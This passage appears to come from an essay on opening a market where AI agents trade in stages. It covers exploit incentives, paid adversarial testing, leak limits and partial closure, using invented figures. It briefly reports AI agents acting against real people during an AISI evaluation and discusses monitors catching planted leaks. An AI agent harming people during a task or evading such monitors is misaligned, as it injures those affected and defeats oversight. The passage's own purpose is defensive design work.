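Opening a market changes what participants can gain. Suppose a flaw lets an agent collect 10,000 extra credits a day, and finding it costs $500 in skilled work. While credits are worth nothing outside the market, hardly anyone has a reason to look for the flaw. Once outsiders will pay one cent per credit, it earns $100 a day and covers the cost of finding it in five days. If nobody looked for flaws during the sealed test, we would expect a clean record whether or not this one existed.

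The operator can partly fix this by paying people to attack the sealed market. Tomašev and colleagues include continuous adversarial testing among their safeguards. The reward has to be comparable to what an attacker could earn by exploiting a flaw after the market opens. If the operator would need 60 days to notice the flaw, a thief could make $6,000 from it, so a $200 reward would be unlikely to attract the best attackers. Even a large reward does not guarantee that testers will find every flaw. Jagex believed it had researched every way around its trade limit, but players still invented junk trading.

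Opening a market also brings in new participants. A few dozen companies that join a test by contract have reputations to protect and probably want the market to succeed, but strangers who join later may include professional fraudsters. In games, gold farms multiplied only about four years after the first eBay auctions, so a quiet first month after opening is also weak evidence. People with AI agents could probably organise much faster than the gold farmers did, though.

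Finally, opening the market makes losses real. A company that loses money may stop paying its suppliers, and others may rush to sell their credits before the price falls further. This rush can't happen in a sealed market because participants can't take their money out.

### Opening in stages

Results from a sealed test can justify a small opening, which provides evidence about circumstances the test left out. Each stage needs a measurable condition for starting it, but Moufarek and Bolton give none for the last stage of Google DeepMind's EVE Online plan.

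The table shows how an operator could introduce real losses, outside demand and new participants one at a time, so that if trouble follows, the operator will have a good idea of the cause. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | What changes | Condition for moving on | Limit on what can leave | How to close again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | The operator owns every agent, and the goods are invented | Monitors find 95 of 100 planted leaks, and paid attackers find no new route for 60 days | Research results only | Delete the market |
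| Real losses | 30 known companies trade real goods, which they deliver a week later | Inspectors find no fraud in 3,000 deals | Goods worth $1,000 a day | Cancel deals that await delivery |
| Outside demand | The same companies can exchange credits for dollars | No unofficial dollar price for credits appears within six months | $240 a day | Stop exchanges and buy back credits |
| New participants | Strangers can join if they pay a deposit | Fraud stays below 0.1% of sales for a year | $2,400 a day | Stop new entries and restore the previous limit |

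The figure of 3,000 deals comes from the formula for clean records, since 3 ÷ 3,000 is 0.1%. If inspectors found even one fraud, the operator would need a larger sample to show a rate that low. The companies should not know which deals the inspectors will check.

The most money that can escape before the operator reacts is:

limit per day × days until closure

If the limit is $240 a day and a leak takes 30 days to find and stop, the loss is at most $7,200. An operator should set the limit low enough that it could repay the whole loss. The formula covers only money that leaves through the limited channel, not stolen data or damage done by a robot that an agent hired.

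Operators will usually want to move to the next stage, so they should publish the conditions for doing so before a stage begins and let someone else check the results. AISI recently set conditions in advance. After AI agents acted against real people during one of its tests, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reviewed how it designed its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. A market operator should require measured results as well as completed work like this, such as the share of planted leaks that its monitors find, because it could install better monitors without knowing how many leaks they miss.

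### Closing a market that people depend on

A serious objection to this plan is that the operator may not be able to return to an earlier stage. Each stage gives people assets, customers and habits that they would then have to give up. Jagex, for instance, never brought back RuneScape's general trade limit, even after bots overran the game.

In The Elder Scrolls Online, a reversal was difficult even after half an hour. Some players wanted ZeniMax to return the whole server to an earlier state, which would have removed the leaked gold wherever it had gone. Another player replied, using made-up numbers as an illustration, that this might erase hours of progress for 100,000 people because of a problem that involved 1,000 of them. Restoring individual accounts spared everyone else but gave the gold more time to spread.

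In an agent market, the threat of closure could cause a crash, because companies that expected the operator to stop exchanges would try to sell their credits first. The operator could make this less likely by limiting the total number of credits and keeping enough dollars to buy them all back at the price their owners paid. It could afford this reserve at an early stage, but much less easily once the market is large. A refund also wouldn't replace deliveries that a company was counting on.

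An operator can often limit the damage without closing the whole market. When Valve blocked the resale of new Counter-Strike keys, for example, existing keys did not become worthless. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic responses of increasing severity. These might first raise fees or slow down particular agents, and pause all non-essential activity only if necessary. Normal trade would resume once somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The system would also have to track work that agents delegate, because stopping one agent might leave its contractors running.

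For example, suppose $2,400 a day is leaking from the last stage in the table, and a full closure would take ten days because companies have to settle their contracts. Up to $24,000 could leak before the closure is complete. If the operator immediately restores the earlier limit of $240 a day, at most $2,400 can leak in those ten days.

Partial closure works best for money, because an operator can freeze or refund payments. It can stop more copies of a customer list from leaving the market, but it can't retrieve a copy that has already left or undo an experiment that a laboratory has already run. Channels for sensitive information and physical actions should therefore open last, even if the market has handled payments safely for years.
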